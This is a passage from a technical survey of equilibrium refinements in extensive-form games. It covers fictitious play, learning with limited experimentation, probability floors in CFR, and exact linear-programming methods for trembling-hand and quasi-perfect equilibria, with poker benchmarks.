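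The converse uses the same continuity. If (σ, μ) is a sequential equilibrium, then by consistency there is a sequence of fully mixed profiles that converges to σ and whose Bayes beliefs converge to μ. Since ρ_I is zero at (σ, μ), it goes to zero along that sequence. Together, the two directions give essentially Kreps and Wilson's equivalent definition of sequential equilibrium, which doesn't use beliefs.

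All the numbers in an assessment lie between 0 and 1, so every sequence of assessments has a subsequence that converges. If the profiles are fully mixed and conditional regret vanishes at every information set, the limit of every convergent subsequence is a sequential equilibrium, even if the full sequence never converges.

Any program can make its profiles fully mixed, for example by blending the nth profile with uniformly random play at weight 1/n. Every limit is then consistent. Making play sensible at rarely reached information sets is much harder, because a small overall shortfall can hide a large one there, as in the thousand-game version of Guess-the-Ace. If play reaches I with probability r(I), a better strategy from I onwards raises the player's overall payoff by r(I)·ρ_I. When no player can gain more than ε overall, it follows only that

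ρ_I ≤ ε / r(I)

A small overall error guarantees that the limit is a sequential equilibrium only if the error shrinks faster than the reach probability of every information set. The summed-reach bound for CFR fails for a similar reason when the other players' strategies lead to an information set I too rarely.

### Fictitious play in a game tree

Long before CFR, game theorists satisfied the condition on rare information sets by having players choose a best reply at every information set in every step, including those that play would not reach. The method is a form of fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 for games with a single simultaneous move. In each step, every player chooses a best reply to the average of the opponents' past choices. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach the set of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

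Hendon, Jacobsen and colleagues (1990), in *A Learning Process for Games*, carried the process over to game trees. It starts from a prior profile σ⁰ with a weight w, as if the players had already seen w steps of it. They assumed that the prior is fully mixed and that w is positive, and they treated each information set as if a separate agent moved there. After s steps the average profile is

σˢ(a | I) = (w · σ⁰(a | I) + N(I, a)) / (w + s)

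where N(I, a) is the number of steps so far in which the agent at I chose a. In the next step, every agent chooses a best reply to σˢ.

The prior's share of the average shrinks but never reaches zero. An action with prior probability p keeps an average probability of at least wp/(w + s), so every average profile is fully mixed and Bayes' rule determines beliefs at every information set. The agent at I can affect payoffs only on paths that pass through I. Those paths have positive probability, so the agent's best reply in the whole game is also its best reply given arrival at I and the Bayes beliefs there.

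Hendon and colleagues proved that if the averages and their Bayes beliefs both converge, the limit is a sequential equilibrium. To see why, suppose the limit gives positive probability to an action a at I although another action there is strictly better. By continuity, a is also worse against all averages after some step S. The agent never chooses a after that step, so the average probability of a is at most (w + S)/(w + s), which goes to zero. This contradicts the assumption, so the limit uses only optimal actions. Checking one action at a time is enough because the beliefs are consistent.

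In Guess-the-Ace, suppose the prior is 50/50 everywhere and w = 1. In every step player 1 quits and player 2 guesses "not the ace", so after s steps player 1's offer and player 2's guess of "the ace" each have average probability 1/(2(s + 1)). Player 2's belief that the card is the ace stays at 1/52. CFR could get stuck in this game if player 1 began by quitting for certain, which a fully mixed prior rules out.

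The prior also has a drawback, because it alone can determine which sequential equilibrium the process reaches. In the game where player 1 chooses Out, L or R, Out is always better, so player 1 chooses it at every step. L and R then keep the proportions they had in the prior. If the prior gave them equal probabilities, player 2's belief in L stays at 1/2, above the threshold of 9/19, and player 2 learns l. If the prior made R twice as likely as L, the belief stays at 1/3 and player 2 learns r. Both limits are sequential equilibria.

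Fictitious play of this kind cannot reach every sequential equilibrium either. The belief that L has probability 1 is consistent in that game, but a fixed ratio of two positive numbers never gives it. Groes, Jacobsen and Sloth (1999), in *Adaptive learning in extensive form games and sequential equilibrium*, studied a wider class of processes, defined by conditions on how a learning sequence may develop. They proved that the sequences meeting these conditions lead to all the sequential equilibria and to no other assessments.

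The limit-point argument yields a characterization of the same form, with full mixing and vanishing conditional regret as its two conditions. Every limit point of a sequence that meets both conditions is a sequential equilibrium, which is the useful direction for designing algorithms. Conversely, every sequential equilibrium is the limit of such a sequence, but the sequence may be one that no sensible learner would follow. For example, for the limiting belief to put probability one on L, player 1's probability of playing R must fall to zero faster than that of L, even though both moves are mistakes.

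### Two versions, and a problem with averages

A player who moves more than once can respond in two ways: by choosing the best action at each information set, assuming their own later choices will follow the averages, or by working out a best plan for the whole game. Castiglione and Arslan (2025), in *Fictitious Play in Extensive-Form Games of Imperfect Information*, describe both options and point out that they coincide when each player moves only once. Hendon, Whitta-Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *Fictitious play in extensive form games*, considered the choice of definition somewhat problematic. They studied two definitions and showed that under either one, given a weak condition of initial uncertainty, every convergence point is a sequential equilibrium.

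The two options can differ in Safe-or-risky. With a 50/50 prior and w = 1, the average at the second choice still puts probability 1/(2(s + 1)) on −1,000. A player who relies on the averages expects to lose 500/(s + 1) by going on, and so takes the 0 immediately in every step. A player who plans ahead intends to choose 0 at the second choice, so going on is worth exactly as much as stopping, and the player may do either. The first player ends at the game's only EFPE, while the second may end at a QPE in which the player goes on, and both are sequential equilibria.

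The 1996 article presents fictitious play as thinking that players do before a game they will play once. The process has to be imaginary because, as Castiglione and Arslan observe, each player must know everyone's payoffs to work out everyone's best replies at all information sets, including those that play would never reach.

This is no obstacle for computation, since a program knows the rules of the game. A more serious obstacle is that the process averages the choices at each information set separately, with equal weight for every step. CFR has to avoid this, because separate averages can earn a different payoff from the plans they come from, and Robinson's theorem is about averages of whole plans. Her theorem applies if the players plan ahead and weight each step by their own reach probability, but then the averages stop changing at information sets that a player's own best replies avoid,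 as CFR's averages do in Safe-or-risky. The proof that limits are sequentially rational therefore relies on equal weights, while the proof that the process approaches equilibrium in zero-sum games relies on reach weights.

### Convergence points and convergence

Most of these theorems describe the limit if there is one, but Hendon and colleagues proved in 1996 that fictitious play does converge in generic games of perfect information, where every player sees all earlier moves and there are no payoff ties. A player with the last move has one best action, whatever the others do, and chooses it at every step. The average strategy at that move therefore approaches always playing that action. Eventually the players one move earlier have a fixed best action too, and so on back to the start.

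With hidden information there is no such starting point. In 1963 Lloyd Shapley found a simultaneous-move game in which fictitious play cycles forever. For processes that don't converge, Hendon and colleagues could show in 1990 only that the pure strategies still in use are rationalizable, meaning roughly that each is a best reply to something the opponents might reasonably do. The proof for convergence points fails here because an action that is bad near one cluster point may be good near another, so the players never stop choosing it.

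Even in some zero-sum games, the players' average strategies in fictitious play approach the set of equilibria but never settle on one, as Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. This happens under any tie-breaking rule if a player's equilibrium strategies form a set of positive size, all of them are fully mixed, and the player's average strategy starts outside the set.

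In one of Moon's example games, player 1 chooses heads or tails, and player 2 chooses heads, tails or "safe". Player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if both choose the same side, nothing if they choose different sides, and 25 cents after "safe". Player 1 can secure 25 cents on average by playing heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While player 1's share of heads so far is inside that range, player 2's best reply is "safe", which pays player 1 the same for heads as for tails. The side player 1 currently favors therefore stays ahead, and player 1 repeats it until the share leaves the range. Player 2 then chooses the opposite side a few times, which pays player 1 nothing, so player 1 switches and the share moves back to the other end of the range. Each crossing takes about twice as many steps as all the steps before it.

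The drift can harm other players, though not player 1, since every strategy along the way is an equilibrium strategy for player 1. Suppose a spectator can either bet on player 1's side, winning 1 for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one, or take a sure 0.7. The spectator's best reply is to bet on heads when player 1's average probability of heads is above 0.7, bet on tails when it is below 0.3, and take the 0.7 in between. When that average passes 1/2, a bet is worth only 0.5, but the spectator's average strategy still puts about 24% of its weight on bets and so gives up about 0.05. The average profile is therefore not an equilibrium, even though every choice was a best reply when the spectator made it, and the drift brings the process back to this point again and again. Fictitious play therefore needs its averages to converge to guarantee an equilibrium. A process whose conditional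 regret vanishes at every information set does not, since all its cluster points are sequential equilibria.

Averages may also converge while the players do badly. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps devised a game in which two players each earn 1 if they choose different letters, A or B, and 0 if they choose the same one. Each player starts with weight 1 on the other choosing A and √2 on the other choosing B. Both expect B and play A, then both expect A and play B, and they keep alternating this way. The averages approach the equilibrium in which both mix 50/50, which is worth 1/2 to each player, but they earn 0 in every round.

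### False beliefs that survive experience

Players who learn by playing a game see only the path it took, not what anyone would have done elsewhere, so they see much less than players in fictitious play. Fudenberg and Kreps (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria*, studied a group of people who play one game repeatedly, forecast each other's actions from past play and maximize their immediate payoff. These players may never learn how others act in parts of the tree that play doesn't reach infinitely often, so their beliefs about those parts can differ indefinitely.

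The stable points of this kind of learning are self-confirming equilibria. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define one as a profile in which each player's strategy is a best reply to that player's beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere in the tree. These beliefs are forecasts of what other players will do, unlike the beliefs in an assessment, which are probabilities over the positions in an information set.

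*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) reproduces a three-player example. Player 1 chooses A or D. After A, player 2 chooses a, which ends the game, or d. After D or d, player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two was played.

| Path | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D, L | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D, R | 0 | 3 | x |
| A, d, L | 3 | 0 | 0 |
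| A, d, R | 0 | 3 | y |

Suppose player 1 expects player 3 to choose R, and player 2 expects player 3 to choose L. Player 1 then expects 0 from D and prefers A, while player 2 expects 0 from d and prefers a. They play A and a every time, and each player earns 1. Player 3 never moves, so players 1 and 2 never see anything that contradicts their forecasts.

One of the forecasts must be wrong, and no Nash equilibrium has this outcome. If player 3 chooses L with probability p, player 1 stays with A only if 3p ≤ 1, which means p ≤ 1/3, and player 2 stays with a only if 3(1 − p) ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 2/3.

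Knowing each other's payoffs would help the players only in some cases. If x and y are both positive, player 3 should choose R whether D or d happened, and players 1 and 2 can work this out. If both are negative, the same holds for L. But if x and y have opposite signs, player 3's best choice depends on whether D or d is more likely to have happened, and players 1 and 2 can go on disagreeing even if everyone knows all the payoffs.

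The example needs three players because two of them must disagree about a third. Fudenberg and Levine note that in two-player games, self-confirming equilibria lead to the same outcomes as Nash equilibria, provided each role has a single set of beliefs. When many people take turns in a role, their beliefs can differ. Suppose half the people in the role of player 1 choose Out for a sure 1, wrongly expecting a bad reply to In, while the other half choose In and earn 2. Those who choose Out never see the reply that would change their minds. Fudenberg and Levine report that such departures from Nash equilibrium seem to occur in experiments.

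Gilli (1999), in *Adaptive Learning in Imperfect Monitoring Games*, proves a result similar in form to the theorem of Groes and colleagues. A stable profile is compatible with adaptive learning if and only if it is a conjectural equilibrium, in which players' beliefs need only be consistent with what they can observe. What learners observe thus determines whether the resulting concept is weaker or stronger than Nash equilibrium.

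Castiglione and Arslan ask when learning of this limited kind converges. Their players know the tree and their own payoffs, see only the path of play, and choose a best reply to the averages of past moves at each information set. In games where all players have the same payoffs, they prove that the averages approach the set of Nash equilibria under a condition on information sets that a round doesn't visit. If players also discount old observations and sometimes repeat their last move, play settles on one path forever. The proofs treat a profile as a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing their choice at a single information set. This test is correct when each player moves at most once on any path, but it fails in the In-or-Out game, where a player who plans Out twice gains nothing by changing either choice alone but gains 1 by changing both. Such a player can break the tie in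 favor of Out in every round. Even without this problem, the theorem could not lead to sequential equilibrium, because play that settles on one path stops producing evidence about the others. Castiglione and Arslan leave two-player zero-sum games as an open problem.

### How much experimentation is enough

Sometimes trying an action that looks inferior can reveal that a forecast is wrong. In the three-player game, let x = y = 1, so that player 3 would always choose R. Player 2 wrongly expects L, as confidently as if it had already seen L ten times. Player 2 should switch to d once the estimated probability of R exceeds 1/3, which takes six observations of R, because 6/16 is above 1/3 and 5/15 is not. If player 1 tries D once in a hundred rounds, player 2 has seen R six times after about 600 rounds. If player 1 tries D with probability 1/t in round t, the expected number of trials reaches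 six after about 227 rounds. If the probability is 1/t², the expected number of trials always stays below 1.65, so the false belief will usually survive.

Fudenberg and Levine, drawing on earlier work by Fudenberg and Kreps, conclude that outcomes that are not Nash equilibria cannot persist if players try every action infinitely often at every information set on the path of play. For sequential equilibrium, players must do the same at the other information sets too. This is much more demanding, because players may reach those information sets only after someone else experiments. If everyone experiments with probability 1/t in round t, a player who moves only after someone else's experiment will experiment in that round with probability 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the player almost surely experiments only finitely many times.

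The outcome changes if players count their own visits to an information set instead of rounds. A player who experiments with probability 1/n on the nth visit will experiment infinitely often if there are infinitely many visits. The table gives the expected number of experiments in the first million rounds for a player who moves in every round and for a second player who moves only after the first experiments.

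| Probability of experimenting | Player who moves every round | Player who moves only after an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 always | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1/t in round t | 14.4 | 1.64 |
| 1/n on the nth visit | 14.4 | about 3 |

The last number grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Fudenberg and Levine report that Fudenberg and Kreps also thought it unclear whether people at rarely reached information sets would choose to experiment as much as sequential equilibrium requires. In their own earlier work, Fudenberg and Levine derived the amount of experimentation from the players' interests. Players who care enough about future payoffs experiment enough to rule out outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria. It remained open whether they experiment enough to rule out outcomes that aren't subgame perfect.

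Rational experiments also differ from small random mistakes. Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) point out that a rational player may use a dominated strategy to find out how opponents respond. Players may also lack the data to rule out a strategy that their opponents never use. In signaling games, where an informed player moves first, the receiver's beliefs after an unusual signal depend on which types of sender try it most often.

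### Learning the values of moves

All the learners so far forecast what the other players will do. *Learning to play games in extensive form by valuation*, by Jehiel and Samet, proposed a simpler rule for games of perfect information. Players only assign a value to each of their moves, based on past payoffs. On their turn, they choose the move with the highest value with probability 1 − ε and a random move with probability ε. Because of the random moves, play keeps reaching every position, so players can learn good moves at the end of the tree first and then further back.

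With ε fixed at 0.1 and two moves at each position, a player makes the intended move 95% of the time, so a path of five moves occurs as intended only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A smaller ε improves play in the long run, but players take longer to correct early mistakes.

In Pak's *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games* (2006), experiments die out on their own. Players always choose the move with the highest estimated value, but their estimates contain errors, and the error for a move shrinks only as the player gains experience of that move. In one version, each move has an urn of cards that record the payoffs it has led to, plus one wild card. The player draws a card from the urn of each available move and chooses the move whose card has the highest value. A wild card gives a random value that can be arbitrarily high.

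After N uses of a move, its urn yields the wild card with probability 1/(N + 1). This probability doesn't change while the player neglects the move. If N is 9 and a wild value beats the alternatives one time in five, the player tries the move again about once in 50 visits. As a result, players almost surely use every move in the game infinitely often, even though they don't intend to experiment.

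Pak proves that the probability of a subgame-perfect path goes to 1 if the game has no ties that matter and the average value of a move approaches any payoff that almost always follows it. The share of rounds with such a path also goes to 1, and the same is true of play from every position onwards, including those off the usual path. Other paths still occur infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs.

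*Learning in extensive-form games* (1995) covers laboratory experiments in which people played three games with similar perfect equilibria. As the players gained experience, their behavior approached the perfect equilibrium in only two of the games.

In games with hidden information, the values of moves partly replace beliefs. In the game with Out, L and R, suppose player 1 normally chooses Out but tries L and R equally often. Player 2's average payoff approaches 0.5 for l and 0.45 for r, so player 2 learns l. If player 1 tries R twice as often as L, the averages approach 0.33 and 0.6, and player 2 learns r. Player 2 never stores a belief but acts as if it held the one given by Bayes' rule.

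However, Pak's convergence proof does not extend to such games, because it works backwards through moves whose payoffs eventually become constant. When equilibrium requires players to randomize, as with bluffing in poker, the payoff after a move keeps varying however long they play, so the condition linking a move's value to its usual payoff never applies.

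## Forcing every action to be played with small probability

Players who learn from experience may experiment too rarely to correct bad plans at positions that other players seldom lead to. A program that computes strategies for all the players can instead require every action to have at least some small probability and look for an equilibrium under that rule. It can keep that probability fixed or work out what happens as it goes to zero. With CFR, this method gives approximate answers for large games, and with linear programming it gives exact answers for smaller ones.

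### Games with a floor

For ε > 0, the perturbed game Γ(ε) has the same tree, information sets and payoffs as the original game, but players must play every action at every information set with probability at least ε. An EFPE is a limit of equilibria of Γ(ε) as ε goes to zero.

In Guess-the-Ace with a floor of 0.01, player 1 would like to quit every time but must make the offer in one game out of a hundred. The guess now affects player 2's expected payoff, so in equilibrium player 2 guesses "not the ace" as often as the rule allows, with probability 0.99. As the floor goes to zero, this probability goes to 1.

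The floor has a cost while it is in place. Player 2 must guess "ace" after one offer in a hundred and so earns about $971 per offer instead of $981. Player 1 gives away about $9.71 per game. More generally, let n be the largest number of actions at any information set, D the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, and k the largest number of moves that a player can still make from I onwards. In an equilibrium of Γ(ε), the conditional regret at any information set I that chance can lead to satisfies

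ρ_I ≤ k · n · ε · D

A player can approximate their best strategy from I onwards with no floor by following it with probability 1 − nε at each move and otherwise choosing an action uniformly at random. This modified strategy respects the floor and departs from the best strategy with probability at most knε, so it lowers the expected payoff by at most knεD. The equilibrium strategy does at least as well, since play reaches I with positive probability and the player has no profitable deviation that respects the floor, so conditional regret at I is at most knεD. As ε goes to zero, conditional regret vanishes at every such information set along a sequence of fully mixed profiles. The limit-point argument then shows that the limit is a sequential equilibrium.

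The floor also determines beliefs. In the game with Out, L and R, player 1 always prefers Out, so L and R are each played with probability ε. Player 2 therefore assigns probability 1/2 to L and learns to play l. If the floor were ε for L and ε² for R, the probability assigned to L would go to 1 as ε goes to 0. With the two floors swapped, it would go to 0 and player 2 would learn to play r. Farina and Gatti (2016) note in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* that floors like these, which are polynomials in ε and may differ between actions, are enough to reach every EFPE. A uniform floor reaches only some of them.

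### Strategies as weights on sequences

A computer can handle these rules efficiently if it describes strategies in a different way. The probability of reaching an end of the tree is a product of many action probabilities, which makes the equilibrium conditions non-linear. The sequence form, which Bernhard von Stengel developed in the 1990s, removes the products. A sequence σ is a list of one player's own actions from the start of the game, and its realization weight x(σ) is the product of the probabilities that the player gives to those actions. Under perfect recall, exactly one sequence σ_I of the player's own actions leads to each of the player's information sets I. A list of weights describes a strategy exactly when no weight is negative and

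x(∅) = 1 and, for every I, x(σ_I) = Σ_a x(σ_I a)

where ∅ is the empty sequence and σ_I a is σ_I followed by action a. A player with two actions at each of 30 information sets has more than a billion plans but only 61 sequences.

If player 1 uses weights x and player 2 uses weights y, player 1's expected payoff is

Σ_σ Σ_τ x(σ) · A(σ, τ) · y(τ)

Here A(σ, τ) is the sum of the payoffs at all end positions where the players' sequences are σ and τ, each multiplied by the probability of the chance moves leading there. The payoff is linear in each player's weights, so in a two-player zero-sum game a linear program can find an equilibrium strategy. The program has one variable for each of the player's sequences and one for each of the opponent's information sets, which stands for the payoff to which the opponent can hold the player from that point on.

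Guess-the-Ace shows what this program leaves open. Player 2 chooses weights x_ace and x_not that add up to 1, and v is the payoff to which player 1 can hold player 2:

maximize v, subject to v ≤ 0 and v ≤ 1,000 · (x_ace + 51 · x_not)/52

The first limit comes from quitting and the second from making the offer. The maximum is v = 0 for every choice of weights, so a solver may return any guess, including the ace. Larger games have a second gap, because an action's probability is the ratio x(σa)/x(σ), which is zero divided by zero at any information set the player's own strategy avoids.

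Both kinds of floor are linear conditions on the weights for any given ε:

- for an EFPE, x(σa) ≥ ε · x(σ), so that every action has probability at least ε;
- for a QPE, x(σ) ≥ ε^|σ|, where |σ| is the number of actions in σ.

*Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) introduced the second rule and proved that every limit of equilibria under it is a QPE. To see why, take a plan for play from some information set onwards that uses only actions with probability above ε. Every sequence in this plan has more weight than its floor, so the player can move a little weight to any other plan without any sequence falling below its floor. In equilibrium no such shift raises the player's payoff, so the original plan must be a best one.

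In Safe-or-risky, the two floors lead to different behaviour. With a floor on actions, a player who goes on with probability w picks −1,000 with probability at least ε at the second choice and so loses at least 1,000εw. The player therefore keeps w as small as possible. With a floor on sequences, "go on, then −1,000" must have weight ε². The loss is 1,000ε² for every w between ε and 1 − ε, so the player has no reason to avoid the second choice. In a QPE, players ignore their own future mistakes because the floor on sequences fixes the total weight of those mistakes in advance.

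Giving all sequences the same minimum weight ε can lead, as ε goes to zero, to a limit that isn't even subgame perfect. Farina and Sandholm (2021) show this in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* with a zero-sum game. Player 1 chooses a, for a payoff of 2, or b. After b, player 2 chooses r or s. Player 1 gets 0 after s, and after r chooses between c, worth 1, and d, worth −2. Player 1 should choose c, so player 2 should choose s. But if "b, c" and "b, d" must each have weight at least ε, player 1 gives b the smallest possible weight, 2ε, and splits it evenly between them. Player 1 then picks d half the time after b, however small ε is, and player 2 does better with r. Under the rule of Miltersen and Sørensen, b has weight ε and "b, d" only ε², so the probability of d after b goes to zero.

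### Building the floor into CFR

Linear programs become too large at around 10⁸ positions, by the estimate in Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*. For larger games, Farina and colleagues built the action floor into CFR. Regret matching can choose any probabilities, including zero, so their method lets it choose freely and then maps its choice into the allowed region. At an information set with n actions, the corners of this region are the n distributions that play one action as often as the rule permits and all others with probability ε. With three actions and ε = 0.01, the corners are the columns of the matrix

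| | Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Corner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Action 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Action 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Regret matching treats the corners as its actions. If it gives them weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, action i has probability ε + (1 − nε)λᵢ. With ε = 0.01 and regret totals of 3, 1 and −2, the weights are 3/4, 1/4 and 0, and the actions have probabilities 0.7375, 0.2525 and 0.01.

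The regrets must refer to corners too. Playing corner i means playing action i with probability 1 − nε and every action with an additional probability ε, so its regret is

(1 − nε) · g(aᵢ) + ε · Σ_j g(a_j)

where g(a) is the ordinary counterfactual regret for action a. The program can compute this from the numbers CFR already has, at almost no extra cost. Farina and colleagues prove the same bound on external regret in Γ(ε) as for ordinary CFR.

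The floor fixes both failures of CFR at unreached information sets. In the run of Guess-the-Ace where player 1 started by always quitting, player 2 stayed at 50/50 forever. With the floor, player 1 must start by offering with probability at least 0.01, which is enough for player 2 to put the highest allowed probability on the right guess in the next round.

In Safe-or-risky without a floor, the average strategy at the second choice always picked −1,000 half the time, because only the first round had any weight in that average. With a floor of 0.01, each later round also gets a little weight. The average probability of −1,000 is then about 3.3% after 1,000 rounds and 1.02% after 100,000, close to the 1% floor.

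### Experiments on Leduc poker

Farina and colleagues tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game often used as a benchmark. The deck has two copies of each card. Each player pays one chip and receives a private card, and there is a round of betting before and after the dealer reveals a shared card. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. The experiments used decks with three and five ranks, and minimum action probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001.

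They measured the sum of the players' regrets in the original game and the largest conditional regret at any information set. At first, CFR+ with a floor reduced overall regret almost as fast as CFR+ without one, but it stopped improving once the forced mistakes became the main source of error.

The methods differed far more in conditional regret. In the five-rank game, the largest conditional regret for ordinary CFR+ was about a hundred times that of the version with a floor, and in the three-rank game it was more than ten times. The largest possible value is 23 chips, and Farina and colleagues judge the ordinary methods poor even relative to that maximum.

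Probability floors of 0.005 to 0.01 worked best. With a floor of 0.001, rarely reached information sets took a long time to improve. With 0.05 or 0.1, they improved quickly and then stopped at a fairly high regret. This fits the bound knεD, which is proportional to the floor ε.

Kroer and colleagues got the same benefit without CFR by putting the floor into the excessive gap technique, which treats the game as a problem in which one player maximizes and the other minimizes. The technique repeatedly computes smoothed best replies, in which an added function discourages extreme strategies, and gradually reduces the smoothing. Kroer and colleagues rescaled the smoothing function to fit the allowed region and proved that the error in Γ(ε) falls at a rate of 1/T. Their bound on the number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the floor. In five-rank Leduc, the largest conditional regret was again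 about a hundred times smaller than without a floor, and the best floors were again 0.005 to 0.01.

### What a fixed floor buys, and its price

With a fixed floor, these methods approach an equilibrium of the perturbed game, which may be quite different from any EFPE or QPE. Suppose a single player can take a sure 0.995 or go on and choose between 1 and 0. With a floor of 0.01, going on is worth at most 0.99, so the player takes the sure payment as often as the floor allows. With any floor below 0.005, going on is better. The only EFPE goes on with certainty, while the equilibrium at 0.01 does so with probability 0.01, even though its conditional regret is only about 0.005.

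The price of a floor is the time it takes to learn at information sets that play reaches only through forced mistakes. CFR's average regret given arrival is at most D√(|A|/S), where |A| is the number of actions and S is the summed reach by chance and the other players. If an opponent must make d unattractive moves on the way to I, and chance contributes nothing to the rarity, S is at least T·ε^d after T rounds. With two actions, D = 1 and a target accuracy of 0.01, S must be 20,000, so the bound calls for T = 20,000/ε^d rounds:

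| Opponent mistakes on the way | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |

These numbers cover regret within Γ(ε) over the history of play. The guarantee for the average profile is weaker. If no player can gain more than δ overall in Γ(ε), then

ρ_I ≤ k · n · ε · D + δ/r(I)

where r(I) is the probability that play reaches I. Unlike in the original game, r(I) cannot shrink towards zero as learning goes on, so a small enough δ secures sensible play everywhere. But three forced mistakes at ε = 0.01 make r(I) about one in a million, and bringing the second term down to 0.01 requires δ = 10⁻⁸. Even if the error of the whole game fell as √(2/T), as for a single two-action decision, this would take 2 × 10¹⁶ rounds. A method with error proportional to 1/T needs about 10⁸ rounds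 times a constant that grows with the size and depth of the game. These are worst-case bounds, and the methods did much better in the Leduc experiments.

Both 2017 articles suggest reducing the floor during learning, to combine the fast start of a large floor with the accuracy of a small one. The difficulty is choosing how fast to reduce it. If the floor in round t is t^(−a), the summed reach S after d opponent mistakes grows without limit only if a·d is at most 1. For d = 3 and a = 1/6, the regret bound after a million rounds is about 0.03, but the floor is still 0.1. For a = 1/3, the floor falls to 0.01 over the same period, but S is only about 14 and the bound is 0.37. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) gives an algorithm whose latest strategies converge to an EFPE. Other methods shrink the floor together with an entropy term that rewards randomness.

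### Exact answers from linear programs

Linear programming avoids the need to choose how fast ε shrinks, because the program can work out the limit algebraically. In the example with the sure payment of 0.995, going on is better when 1 − ε > 0.995, which means ε < 1/200. For every ε below this threshold, the solution is to go on with probability 1 − ε and then choose 1 with probability 1 − ε. The program can set ε to zero in this formula to get the EFPE.

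The same thing happens in every two-player zero-sum game. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its allowed region, and a basis, a list of the variables that can be nonzero, identifies the corner. For a given basis, solving the equations gives each variable as a ratio of two polynomials in ε. The basis is optimal as long as every ratio in a finite list, called its optimality certificate, is at least zero.

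These ratios cannot keep changing sign near zero. Suppose all the coefficients of a polynomial are integers with absolute value at most μ. For any positive ε up to 1/(2μ), its lowest-order term outweighs all the others together, so the polynomial has the sign of that term. For 1 − 200ε this gives the range up to 1/400, which is below the true threshold of 1/200. If μ is large enough for every possible basis, there is a single value ε* such that any basis optimal at ε* is also optimal at every smaller positive ε. The program can solve the game once at ε*, find the formulas for that basis and take their limits as ε goes to zero.

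The method must take the limits of the action probabilities, not of the weights. In Safe-or-risky with an action floor, "go on" has weight ε and "go on, then 0" has weight ε(1 − ε). Both weights go to zero as ε does, but their ratio, the probability of choosing 0 at the second choice, goes to 1. Miltersen and Sørensen take these limits as the last step of their method, which gives sensible behaviour even at information sets that the final strategies never reach.

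Miltersen and Sørensen gave an explicit ε* for QPE, and Farina and Gatti gave one for EFPE. The number of digits needed to write ε* grows only polynomially with the size of the game, so both methods run in polynomial time. But these values are too small to be practical. For QPE in five-rank Leduc, ε* is around 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³. Ordinary computer arithmetic fails at such values, and exact fractions make the solver extremely slow. Miltersen and Sørensen also described a version that keeps ε as a symbol throughout, but it took 36 minutes on three-rank Leduc.

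Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018), in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, start with a large ε and check whether it is small enough. Their algorithm solves the linear program at ε = 1/10 and expands every entry of the optimality certificate in powers of ε. If the first non-zero coefficient of each entry is positive, the basis is stable, meaning that it remains optimal all the way to zero, and the algorithm takes the limit. Otherwise it halves ε and tries again. The search must end, because every basis that is optimal at ε* or below is stable. Their tests compared the total time with that of an ordinary equilibrium and of the earlier method, which solves once at the guaranteed ε*:

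| Leduc ranks | Nash equilibrium | QPE, earlier method | QPE, new method | EFPE, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 s | 37 s | 2.4 s | 2.7 s |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 28 min | 7 s | 61 s |
| 9 | 4.9 s | over 6 h | 52 s | 23 min |

The earlier method for EFPE failed to finish within six hours on any of these three games. In five-rank Leduc, the new algorithm stopped at ε = 1/2,560, thousands of orders of magnitude above the guaranteed value. It had already tested ε = 1/160, where the basis was unstable. Since 1/160 is in the range of floors that worked best for CFR on Leduc, low conditional regret at a fixed floor does not indicate that the program has found the structure of an exact refinement.

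### Mistakes by one player only

Both refinements assume that all players may make mistakes. A program that executes its strategy perfectly mainly needs to respond well to its opponent's mistakes, so Farina and Sandholm define the one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium. Only the opponent's sequences have minimum probabilities, and the program's strategy is a best reply to the opponent's. The solution is again a limit as ε goes to zero.

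The floors then change only the objective of the program's linear program. In Guess-the-Ace, with player 2 as the machine, the objective becomes

(1 − 2ε) · v + ε · 1,000 · (x_ace + 51 · x_not)/52

The second term is what player 2 earns from the offers that player 1 must make by mistake. The limits on v are the same as before, so every guess still gives v = 0, and the second term breaks the tie in favor of "not the ace". Because ε is tiny, it is never optimal to give up any of the value of the game to exploit mistakes.

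The allowed region never changes, so a solver that has to reduce ε can continue from its last solution. For QPE the floors also change the constants in the constraints, and for EFPE they change the coefficients of the variables, which causes the most numerical trouble. Farina and Sandholm report these times for computing player 1's strategy:

| Game | Ends of the tree | One-sided QPE | QPE | EFPE |
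|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 13 ranks | 98,956 | 8 s | 43 s | 96 s |
| Liar's dice | 147,420 | 27 s | 138 s | 662 s |
| Poker endgame | 21.6 million | 20 min | failed | failed |

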